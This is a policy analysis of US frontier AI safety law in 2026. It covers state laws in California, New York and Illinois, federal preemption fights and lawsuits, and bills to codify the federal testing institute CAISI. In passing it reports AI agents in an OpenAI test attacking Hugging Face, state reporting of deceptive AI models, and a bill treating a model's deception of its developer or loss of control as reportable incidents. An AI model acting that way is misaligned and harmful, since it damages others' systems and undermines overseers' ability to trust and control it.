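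The case is encouraging for advocates in one respect, because a state official investigated the company, demanded documents and sued within four months of the attack, without needing federal permission. But the subpoenas and the lawsuit show the value of a well-staffed attorney general's office more than that of SB 53.

### Illinois and the spread of the model

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. It goes beyond the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish frameworks or undergo audits until a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade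 groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*.

With the Illinois law, all three pieces Ball suggested after the SB 1047 veto had become law somewhere within two years. California returned to the subject of auditing that September, when Newsom signed two more laws. One sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems. The other, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out audits that state law requires. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would add outside verification to the RAISE Act.

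The newer laws won far more support across parties than California's had.

| Bill | Recorded votes |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Assembly 49–15, Senate 29–9 |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Senate 29–8 |
| RAISE Act amendment, New York, 2026 | Senate 58–1 |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | House 110–0, Senate 52–5 |

The Illinois totals come from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Democrats hold 40 of the 59 seats in the Illinois Senate, so at least 12 Republicans must have voted for the bill, and no Republican voted against it in the House. In New York's Senate, where Democrats hold 41 seats, at least 17 Republicans must have backed the amendment. Some may have done so because it weakened a law that Hochul had already signed. The Illinois vote is better evidence of support for regulation, since legislators who opposed it could have voted no.

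### Leicht's warning about poisoned wins

Soon after Vance's speech in Paris, the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, urged advocates to stay away from much of this work. He thought AI safety had the worst position in party politics because Republicans associated it with Democrats, who had never made it a priority. To recover, the movement would have to change its agenda, give up some of its 2023 demands and convince Republicans that the change was real.

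In his view, state victories would make that harder. If advocates backed a broad state AI bill, opponents would blame them for everything in it and cite headlines about start-ups leaving the state in presentations against the next safety bill. He warned against another fight like the one over SB 1047, and against alliances with industries worried about jobs or with environmentalists opposed to data centers. He thought the gains would be too small to justify the risk, because state laws could hardly influence powerful companies that had the federal government behind them. He suggested that advocates might even distance themselves from such laws in public.

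Ball had a similar worry about alliances. After the veto, some supporters of SB 1047 talked about allying with unions and anti-disinformation campaigners to back a much larger bill. Ball feared that this would turn AI safety into "just another generic left-wing cause", though he admitted that the plan might work.

Narrow laws have since fared better than Leicht expected. When Trump attacked state AI laws in December 2025, he cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as his example, not SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for such fast-changing technology. Leicht's own account of how bills pass may explain why narrow laws have done better. He wrote that a policy can win votes from both parties if it is cheap and attracts little attention, and the laws in New York and Illinois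 require documents, reports and audits from a few rich companies.

His warning still applies to the broad bills he mainly had in mind. Trump's order targeted state AI laws in general, so advocates who had never cared about Colorado's law had to defend their own laws against the same order.

Leicht's doubt about how much state laws can achieve has held up better. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law had not prevented OpenAI from testing dangerous models in a poorly secured environment, and it does not let officials stop a test or a release. A supporter could answer that SB 53 was never meant to stop tests or releases, and that legislators won't pass anything stronger until they have a record of such failures.

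### Different rules, few experts and late changes

Companies complain that they will have to follow different rules in every state. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditing laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing.

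The burden of complying with several states' frontier laws looks modest so far. California and New York require frameworks to cover almost the same things, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Both states can also accept reports made under a federal rule at least as strict as their own, if one ever exists. But each state has added its own requirements, such as New York's fees and ownership statements or Illinois's audits, and these could accumulate if many more states follow. OpenAI supported California's auditing laws and in the same blog post asked Congress for national requirements, which would suit a company that wants one set of rules.

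The shortage of expertise is a more serious weakness. California sends reports about deceptive AI models to its disaster-response agency, the Office of Emergency Services, and New York sends them to its financial regulator. Neither agency is known for testing software. *Trust but Verify* urges California to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI, and the notes on the paper's contributors illustrate the shortage. One contributor has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, but another now works at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the project, is at OpenAI. New York's fees should make it easier to pay specialists. Illinois avoids part of the problem by having companies pay outside auditors, although auditors have a reason to be lenient with companies that pay them.

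Governors have also used their veto power to weaken bills. The original RAISE Act applied to models that had cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul's amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, so a heavily funded start-up with an expensive model but few customers is now exempt from most of the duties. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York initially passed an audit provision similar to Illinois's, but the amended act does not require audits.

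The New York law lost much of its force before it applied to anyone, while Democrats held both the governorship and the legislature. Its author, Assembly member Alex Bores, and his allies kept the 72-hour deadline and the new office. Advocates who choose the states because laws last longer there also have to consider that a law can be weakened at this early stage, since a governor can demand changes in private and industry lobbyists need to persuade only one person.

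## Whether the federal government can override state AI laws

A governor can weaken one state's AI law, but the federal government could override the laws of many states at once. Trump and Republicans in Congress have been trying to do that since 2025. By December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules, and no court had struck down a state's frontier safety law.

### How preemption works

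Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. "Federal law" here means the Constitution, treaties, statutes, and regulations that agencies adopt under authority from Congress, but not executive orders.

Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject, or by implication. Courts find implied preemption when a state law conflicts with federal law, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Less often, they conclude that Congress meant to bar states from regulating a whole field. Congress has passed no statute on the most capable AI models, so California's SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with.

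A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a serious incident. Under a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would supersede California's 15-day one. Under a ceiling, the federal deadline would supersede New York's too, and a company could take the full seven days.

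A preempted state law stays on the books, and officials can generally enforce it again if Congress later lifts the preemption.

A president has weaker tools against a state law. He can ask Congress to preempt it, or have the Justice Department sue, but then a judge has to agree that the law violates the Constitution or a federal statute. He can also try to withhold money, but the power to attach conditions to federal grants belongs to Congress. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let the government withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, but Congress had written that condition into a statute. An agency that adds its own condition has to find the authority for it in the law that created the grant.

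### Two failures in Congress

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill. It included no federal safety rules in return. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer, attributes the defeat to objections from both parties and from Republican governors, who raised child safety and states' rights.

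The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Several of his colleagues kept looking for another way to pass it.

By November Republicans were circulating new preemption language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding the language to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. Party leaders left it out of the final text in early December, and Trump acted without Congress within days.

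### The order of 11 December 2025

Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of "50 discordant State ones". Only Congress can create such a standard, so most of the order covers what officials should do in the meantime.

The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order lists two grounds for suing, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, and allows any others the Attorney General finds. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on that list would lose access to some of the remaining money in a federal broadband program, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Trump also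 told agencies to consider giving other discretionary grants only to states that promise not to enforce their AI laws while receiving the money.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, also had to explain when its statute preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

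The order lists exceptions for child safety, for computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and for a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions limit only the bill that Trump's advisers were to recommend to Congress, so the order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

Trump's instruction to Commerce to flag laws that force companies into unconstitutional disclosure matters most for SB 53, because the law consists largely of duties to disclose and report. The FTC's task has little bearing on SB 53, since the law does not require any company to change its model's outputs.

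Officials carried out the order unevenly. The Attorney General created the task force on time, in a memo dated 9 January 2026 (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). Commerce's list was due by 11 March. The broadband penalty applies to states on that list, and the communications regulator's deadline is counted from the list's publication. The FTC's statement was also due on 11 March, but the commission did not vote until 1 July, and then only to seek comments on a draft.

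Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the FTC's draft policy statement as saying that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is also weaker than a regulation, because it explains how the agency interprets its statute, and judges can interpret the statute differently.

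The law firm Baker Botts made a similar point about the order as a whole in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. Creating the task force did not change any company's legal duties. The task force has to pursue uniform national rules through lawsuits and coordination within the executive branch, whereas Congress produced them for airlines by passing the Airline Deregulation Act.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were regulating AI increasingly often, six months after Trump had warned them not to.

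### The lawsuits so far

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought most of the important cases. On 9 April 2026 it sued to stop Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law before the law took effect on 30 June, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, which was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Colorado's was the only state law Trump named in his December order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

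When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act, it based its argument on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not on preemption. It claimed that the law compelled developers to discriminate by race and sex to avoid unequal outcomes and allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being.

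No judge ruled on those claims before Colorado changed the law. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure was not the only cause, because Colorado's industry had attacked the original law for two years and legislators had already delayed it. But a lawsuit can evidently help weaken a state law without producing a ruling. As of late October, the dispute over what remained of the case continued.

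Minnesota has done better. Its law bans "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of real people, and sets a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The law was due to take effect on 1 August. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban violated free speech, and asked for an emergency order two days later. The judge refused, noting that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law.

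The Justice Department then filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state. xAI appealed the same day. The ruling is a limited precedent because the judge did not consider whether the law is constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

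xAI also sued over a California law, AB 2013, under which developers must publish summaries of their training data. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026) lists that case as a win for the state. States have lost at least once, in Montana, where a federal court blocked parts of a law on election deepfakes. That dispute was about free speech too, not preemption.

None of these cases tested SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) would make it harder to challenge SB 53 as a burden on interstate commerce. In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states.

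A free speech challenge is probably the larger danger. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Musk's social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to publish opinions about contested risks. California could answer that a plan for protecting model weights is more like an ordinary safety disclosure than a view on hate speech is. SB 53 also lets each company write its own framework, which helps the state's case.

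### What the 2026 proposals would do to state laws

The litigation could take years and can remove only laws that judges find unlawful, whereas Congress can also override lawful ones. The White House asked Congress to do so in a framework of 20 March 2026, arguing that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The White House would let states keep enforcing general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

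In June officials and members of Congress discussed another deal, in which supporters of child online safety legislation would get their bill in return for accepting limits on some state AI laws. They had not agreed on a text. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) gives a state coalition's subpoena of OpenAI on 12 June as an example of the powers at stake.

A week earlier, on 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released the first detailed offer on frontier safety, a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a document from Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws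 the bill would preempt. The document described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the bill itself does not distinguish this from preemption. SB 53 would therefore stop operating for three years while a federal version of its main duties applied.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a co-sponsor. One of the bill's aims is to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman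 Lori Trahan (2026), the clause matches preemption to the functions that the act takes over.

The effect on SB 53 could depend on what "new" means. If it means duties that states adopt after the federal act, SB 53 would survive, but California could not strengthen it in those three areas. If it means any duty beyond the federal ones, SB 53's frameworks and incident reports would be at risk immediately. The whistleblower rules fall outside the three areas, so they have a better chance of surviving on either reading.

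In September, Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting their own bill, which would also override state AI laws. They had published no text, as Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, so it was impossible to know how much of SB 53 would remain. A month later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It too would override some state laws. The Next Web reported that after safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

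The direction changed in November, after Democrats won the House. On 19 November Trahan published a new section-by-section plan that calls for "floor preemption", meaning the federal bill would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of a separate bill that would also keep stricter state rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

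| Proposal in 2026 | Floor or ceiling | What would happen to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Ceiling on rules for AI development, for three years | Suspended, with similar federal duties in its place |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Ceiling in three areas | Frozen or partly displaced, depending on the word "new" |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Apparently a ceiling | Probably displaced, at least in part |
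| Anthropic's bill, October | Ceiling for the laws it covers | Uncertain until Anthropic rewrites the clause |
| Trahan's plan, November | Floor | Kept where it is stricter |
| Beyer group's outline, November | Floor | Kept where it is stricter |

If a federal law set a minimum standard that states could exceed, someone would still have to decide which law is stricter. For example, California's SB 53 might define incidents more broadly, while the federal law sets a shorter deadline for reporting them. A judge who compared the statutes as a whole could reach a different answer from one who compared them clause by clause.

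### The case for trading state powers for a federal standard

Advocates disagree about whether to accept a ceiling on state AI rules in exchange for a good federal law. Those who would accept one can point to the limits of the state laws, such as SB 53's small fines and the shortage of experts to read the reports. Trahan's office argued in June that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". The federal government has classified intelligence on weapons and cyberattacks, and a testing center that already works with the developers. A federal statute would also cover a company that avoided California, New York and Illinois.

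States might keep their role as enforcers under the trade. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compared the June draft to federal laws on children's privacy and air pollution, which state officials help to enforce. The draft would have let state attorneys general receive the companies' confidential reports and go to court alongside the federal Attorney General. The aim was to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". California, for example, could still have sued if a later administration lost interest.

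Another argument is that preemption is the most valuable thing advocates can offer in exchange for binding duties, because companies want uniform rules from Congress more than anything else. If the Justice Department wins a few cases, or a future Congress passes a moratorium on state AI laws and nothing else, companies will get preemption without accepting those duties.

### The case for refusing

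Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the June draft would turn the minimum protections that state laws now provide into a federal maximum and prevent state lawmakers from addressing new harms from a fast-moving technology. He argued that states had protected the public for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

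Their objection is strongest on enforcement. Officials can stop applying a federal rule without repealing it, as they did with the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. A federal limit on how strict state laws can be would still apply, because companies would invoke it in court themselves. States might then be unable to replace a federal protection that officials had stopped enforcing.

Suppose the federal rules, when enforced, would prevent three times as much harm as the state laws. A permanent federal ceiling on state laws would then be worth accepting only if officials enforced the federal rules more than a third of the time. Letting states enforce those rules too makes this much more likely, unless the duties take effect only after a federal agency issues a rule or names the models they cover.

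The air pollution comparison is less reassuring than Trahan's office suggested. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but lets California do so with a federal waiver. In June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions canceling three of California's waivers. The federal government can therefore remove an exception for the states and leave the preemption in place.

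Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much state law. He wanted Congress to fix the bill rather than abandon it. Seven weeks after the first draft, the FRONTIER Act addressed part of his objection by limiting preemption to three areas.

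The three-year limit is a weaker concession than it looks. The states would regain their powers when the ban expired, but by then companies would have built their compliance around the federal rules and would lobby to extend it. A model released during those three years might also be far more dangerous than those the drafters had in mind.

### The industry's case for one rule

Companies argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily build a different one for each state. If several states regulate how the model is trained, the strictest rule becomes the national rule, and voters in Ohio have no say over a policy made in California. Trump's order adds that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups most, because they have the fewest lawyers. Uniform duties would also let companies shift money from comparing statutes to testing.

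The argument about voters is serious and applies even to well-written state laws. The argument about start-ups is weak against the frontier laws, because the three states' laws are very similar and mainly affect large companies. It is more convincing against rules on hiring, lending and deepfakes, where many more states have legislated and the affected companies are often small.

A federal floor would not give the industry what it wants, because states could still pass stricter laws. Some conservatives won't support a ceiling, which would prevent states from doing so. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

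Advocates who held out have so far received better offers. In 2025, Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI laws with nothing in return. In June 2026, they proposed a three-year ceiling with federal safety duties, and by November Trahan was promising a floor. The November plans are the least certain because the next House will share power with Trump, who has asked for a law that forbids conflicting state rules. Until January 2029, a federal floor will need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

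## The case for putting the federal testing institute into statute

Congress has hardly argued over whether CAISI, the federal testing institute, should have its own statute, though it has fought over preemption for two years. A Senate committee approved the idea by voice vote in 2024, and a House committee approved it unanimously in 2026. The Trump administration also supports it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that codifying CAISI was an "important part of the larger AI agenda", MeriTalk reported.

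Representative Jay Obernolte, who has led most of the House bills, argued for continuity at the same hearing, calling it "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". But the institute survived the 2025 change of president without a statute. In the statement MacKenzie published, Americans for Responsible Innovation credited its survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. The case for a statute therefore depends less on the risk of abolition than on what officials can do to the center while keeping it open.

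CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), Collin Burns lost the director's job within days, and Chris Fall then held it for three months before resigning in July, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier.

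The center also changed its name for the second time in 16 months and stopped publishing its reports on models. Officials didn't need a vote in Congress for any of these changes. The center still publishes guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the center's draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

CAISI also has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. It had about 30 staff in January 2025 and has since lost several senior people, including the safety researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

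### What a statute can fix, and what it leaves open

A statute can require an institute to exist, list its duties, specify who appoints its director and let it pay experts more than the normal government scale. It can also authorize spending, but the money comes from a separate appropriation, which Congress usually sets each year and can set far below the authorized amount. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

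Congress can also fund a body it has never authorized, as it did with CAISI in fiscal 2024 and 2026. The 2026 money came as "up to" $10 million, so officials could spend less. An authorization would mainly give CAISI's supporters a larger figure to cite in budget talks, but they can push for more funding without one. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, one member of Congress said they had already begun to seek more money for the center in the fiscal 2027 appropriations.

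Even a well-funded center would depend on the administration's choices about which models to test first, how hard to press companies for access and whom to hire. A court can sometimes order an agency to perform a duty Congress has made mandatory, but it cannot make the agency perform it well.

### The bills of 2026

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act on 26 February. The new version names CAISI in place of the AI Safety Institute. The center would develop voluntary guidelines and standards "to promote robust long-term innovation in AI", according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). It would also produce benchmarks and evaluations, and work with national laboratories on testing environments. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, according to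 DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan used text from that bill in their 4 June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The center's first purpose in the draft is "continued leadership" in AI research and evaluation. Others include speeding up the secure adoption of AI and measuring and reducing national security risks. The draft also lists 27 duties, from studying defenses against weapons development to listing occupations that deserve more training. A center with 30 staff could not do all of this, and a director with little interest in dangerous models could choose to focus on other duties.

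The draft would also have CAISI license private organizations to audit frontier developers. Developers would have to pay for the audits, and CAISI would read the results and refer violations to the Attorney General. A developer that broke the transparency rules could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation. CAISI could not compel a company to hand over a model for testing.

The draft authorizes $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times the present budget. It would also let the director charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend them without further appropriation. The fees would protect the center from a hostile Congress better than any authorized sum could, but a hostile director could choose not to charge them, since they are optional under the draft.

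Later in June the House Science Committee took up a smaller bill, Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would again rename the center, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and place it inside NIST. The center would "measure risks related to artificial intelligence systems", help companies and agencies share information about them, and maintain American leadership in research. Developers could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests of risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The bill explicitly denies the director any power to regulate or enforce.

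The bill authorizes $20 million a year, double the present budget but only about a quarter of Britain's. It would let the Secretary pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's salary. Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and lift the cap on experts, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers.

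The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, does not mention CAISI. Its stated purpose is "Federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence", and it gives that work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, hire an auditor every year to check their compliance, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according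 to BillTrack50.

| | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None; licensed private bodies get compulsory access to the largest developers |
| Power over companies | None | License auditors; refer violations for prosecution of civil penalties | None | Write rules, license outside assessors, suspend models in an emergency |
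| Who picks the head | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Money authorized | No figure in the sponsors' summary | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | $20 million a year for six years | None, apart from fees for registering developers |
| Position in early December 2026 | Reintroduced, not law | Draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Approved in committee, not law | Sent to committee in July, not law |

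### What a hostile administration could still do

The table compares the two House bills on CAISI with what officials actually did with the center, as if each bill had been in force since the start of 2025.

| What officials did or planned | Under the AI Security and Innovation Act | Under the Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the center | Only Congress could | Only Congress could |
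| Remove a director within days | Still possible | Still possible |
| Rely on an acting head | Still possible after the first appointment | Still possible after the first appointment |
| Stop publishing evaluations of models | Still possible, since publication is optional | Still possible, though the center must publish summaries of audit findings |
| Leave the center out of the June 2026 order | Harder, because the director gets a place in White House talks on AI policy | Harder, for the same reason |
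| Have senior staff answer to the White House | Still possible informally | Still possible informally |

Neither bill would have stopped most of what critics complained about in 2026. The place in White House talks matters more than it may appear, because it might have given CAISI a part in the June 2026 order. Both bills would also require the center to report to Congress every year on its budget, goals and staff shortages. In August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the center had gone quiet, and annual reports would at least give them regular answers to compare.

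An administration could also wait for the statute to expire. The section on the center would lapse three years after enactment under the Great American AI Act draft, and five years after enactment under the House Science bill. If Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, the protection would have run out in December 2029, before the end of the next president's first year. That is a serious flaw in a law meant to provide continuity. CAISI could stay open after the section lapsed, but it would again depend on the Commerce Secretary.

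The FRONTIER Act looks much stronger but relies heavily on one official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions, with no appropriation and no special hiring powers. Unlike every other Under Secretary of Commerce, this one would not need Senate confirmation. Most of the rules would be due within 180 days, which would be hard for an office starting with no staff.

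A hostile Commerce Secretary could leave the post empty. The duty to get an outside judgment on safety begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organization to give one, so without a license it never begins. State attorneys general can enforce the act only after opting in under federal procedures, and a company could argue that they cannot opt in until those procedures exist. The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. Raising them would require a public rulemaking, which opponents could challenge in court.

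Other parts would be harder to stall because they place duties directly on companies. Developers would have to publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors within a year, even if the Under Secretary did nothing. They would also have to publish a report with each new model. Companies tend to follow a clear written duty even when enforcement is doubtful, because a later administration could seek penalties for each day they ignored it.

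Trahan's plan of 19 November would create an Office of AI Security, which addresses part of the criticism. To address the rest, the bill would also need to fund the office, let it hire experts outside the usual pay scale, and set a deadline for filling the top job.

### A weak mandate made permanent

Some advocates fear that a voluntary center would give Congress an excuse to do nothing more. Members could tell voters they had dealt with AI safety, and companies could oppose stronger measures by arguing that a federal body was already handling the issue.

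A clause in both House bills on the center makes this worry more concrete. It would bar federal, state and local governments from using information a company gives the center to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer shared its own tests showing that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen, the center could warn the White House, but no regulator could use those results to act against the company. The drafters presumably thought companies would share little without this protection, but once companies relied on it, they would fight hard to keep it.

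The wider fear has less support, because sponsors of voluntary bills have since gone further. In October 2026 Cantwell joined the Republican senator Mike Rounds in urging the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). She had reintroduced her own voluntary bill less than eight months earlier. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act about a month after House Science approved his voluntary center. CAISI's work with developers is already voluntary, so a statute would not take away any power it has now. Advocates have more reason to oppose the clause on information than codification itself.

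### What happened to the word "safety"

Supporters have changed the wording to win votes. In their 2026 announcement, Young and Cantwell said the new version reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center. The text of the AI Security and Innovation Act that the committee published in mid-June does not contain the word "safety."

The center's duties have changed less than its name. The House Science bill still covers weapons and cyberattacks, and it would have the center support standards on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. The bill does not name loss of human control among the risks to test, but its list is open-ended, so a director could include that risk or ignore it. The FRONTIER Act covers loss of control and, in some circumstances, counts a model's deception of its own developer as a reportable incident.

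A statute that lists the institute's duties can protect testing better than one that only names the institute. Kratsios told the January hearing that CAISI should concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. If a statute required only standards, an administration that agreed with him could stop testing models and still obey the law. Under the House Science bill, the director "shall" evaluate advanced systems from American developers and foreign adversaries. Officials could still do these evaluations badly or in secret, but openly abandoning them would violate the statute.

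Whistleblowers did worse in the bargaining, because the FRONTIER Act left out a section of the Great American AI Act draft that protected employees who reported dangers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that workers could still report incidents through the bill's confidential channel but would have no protection if their employer then fired them.

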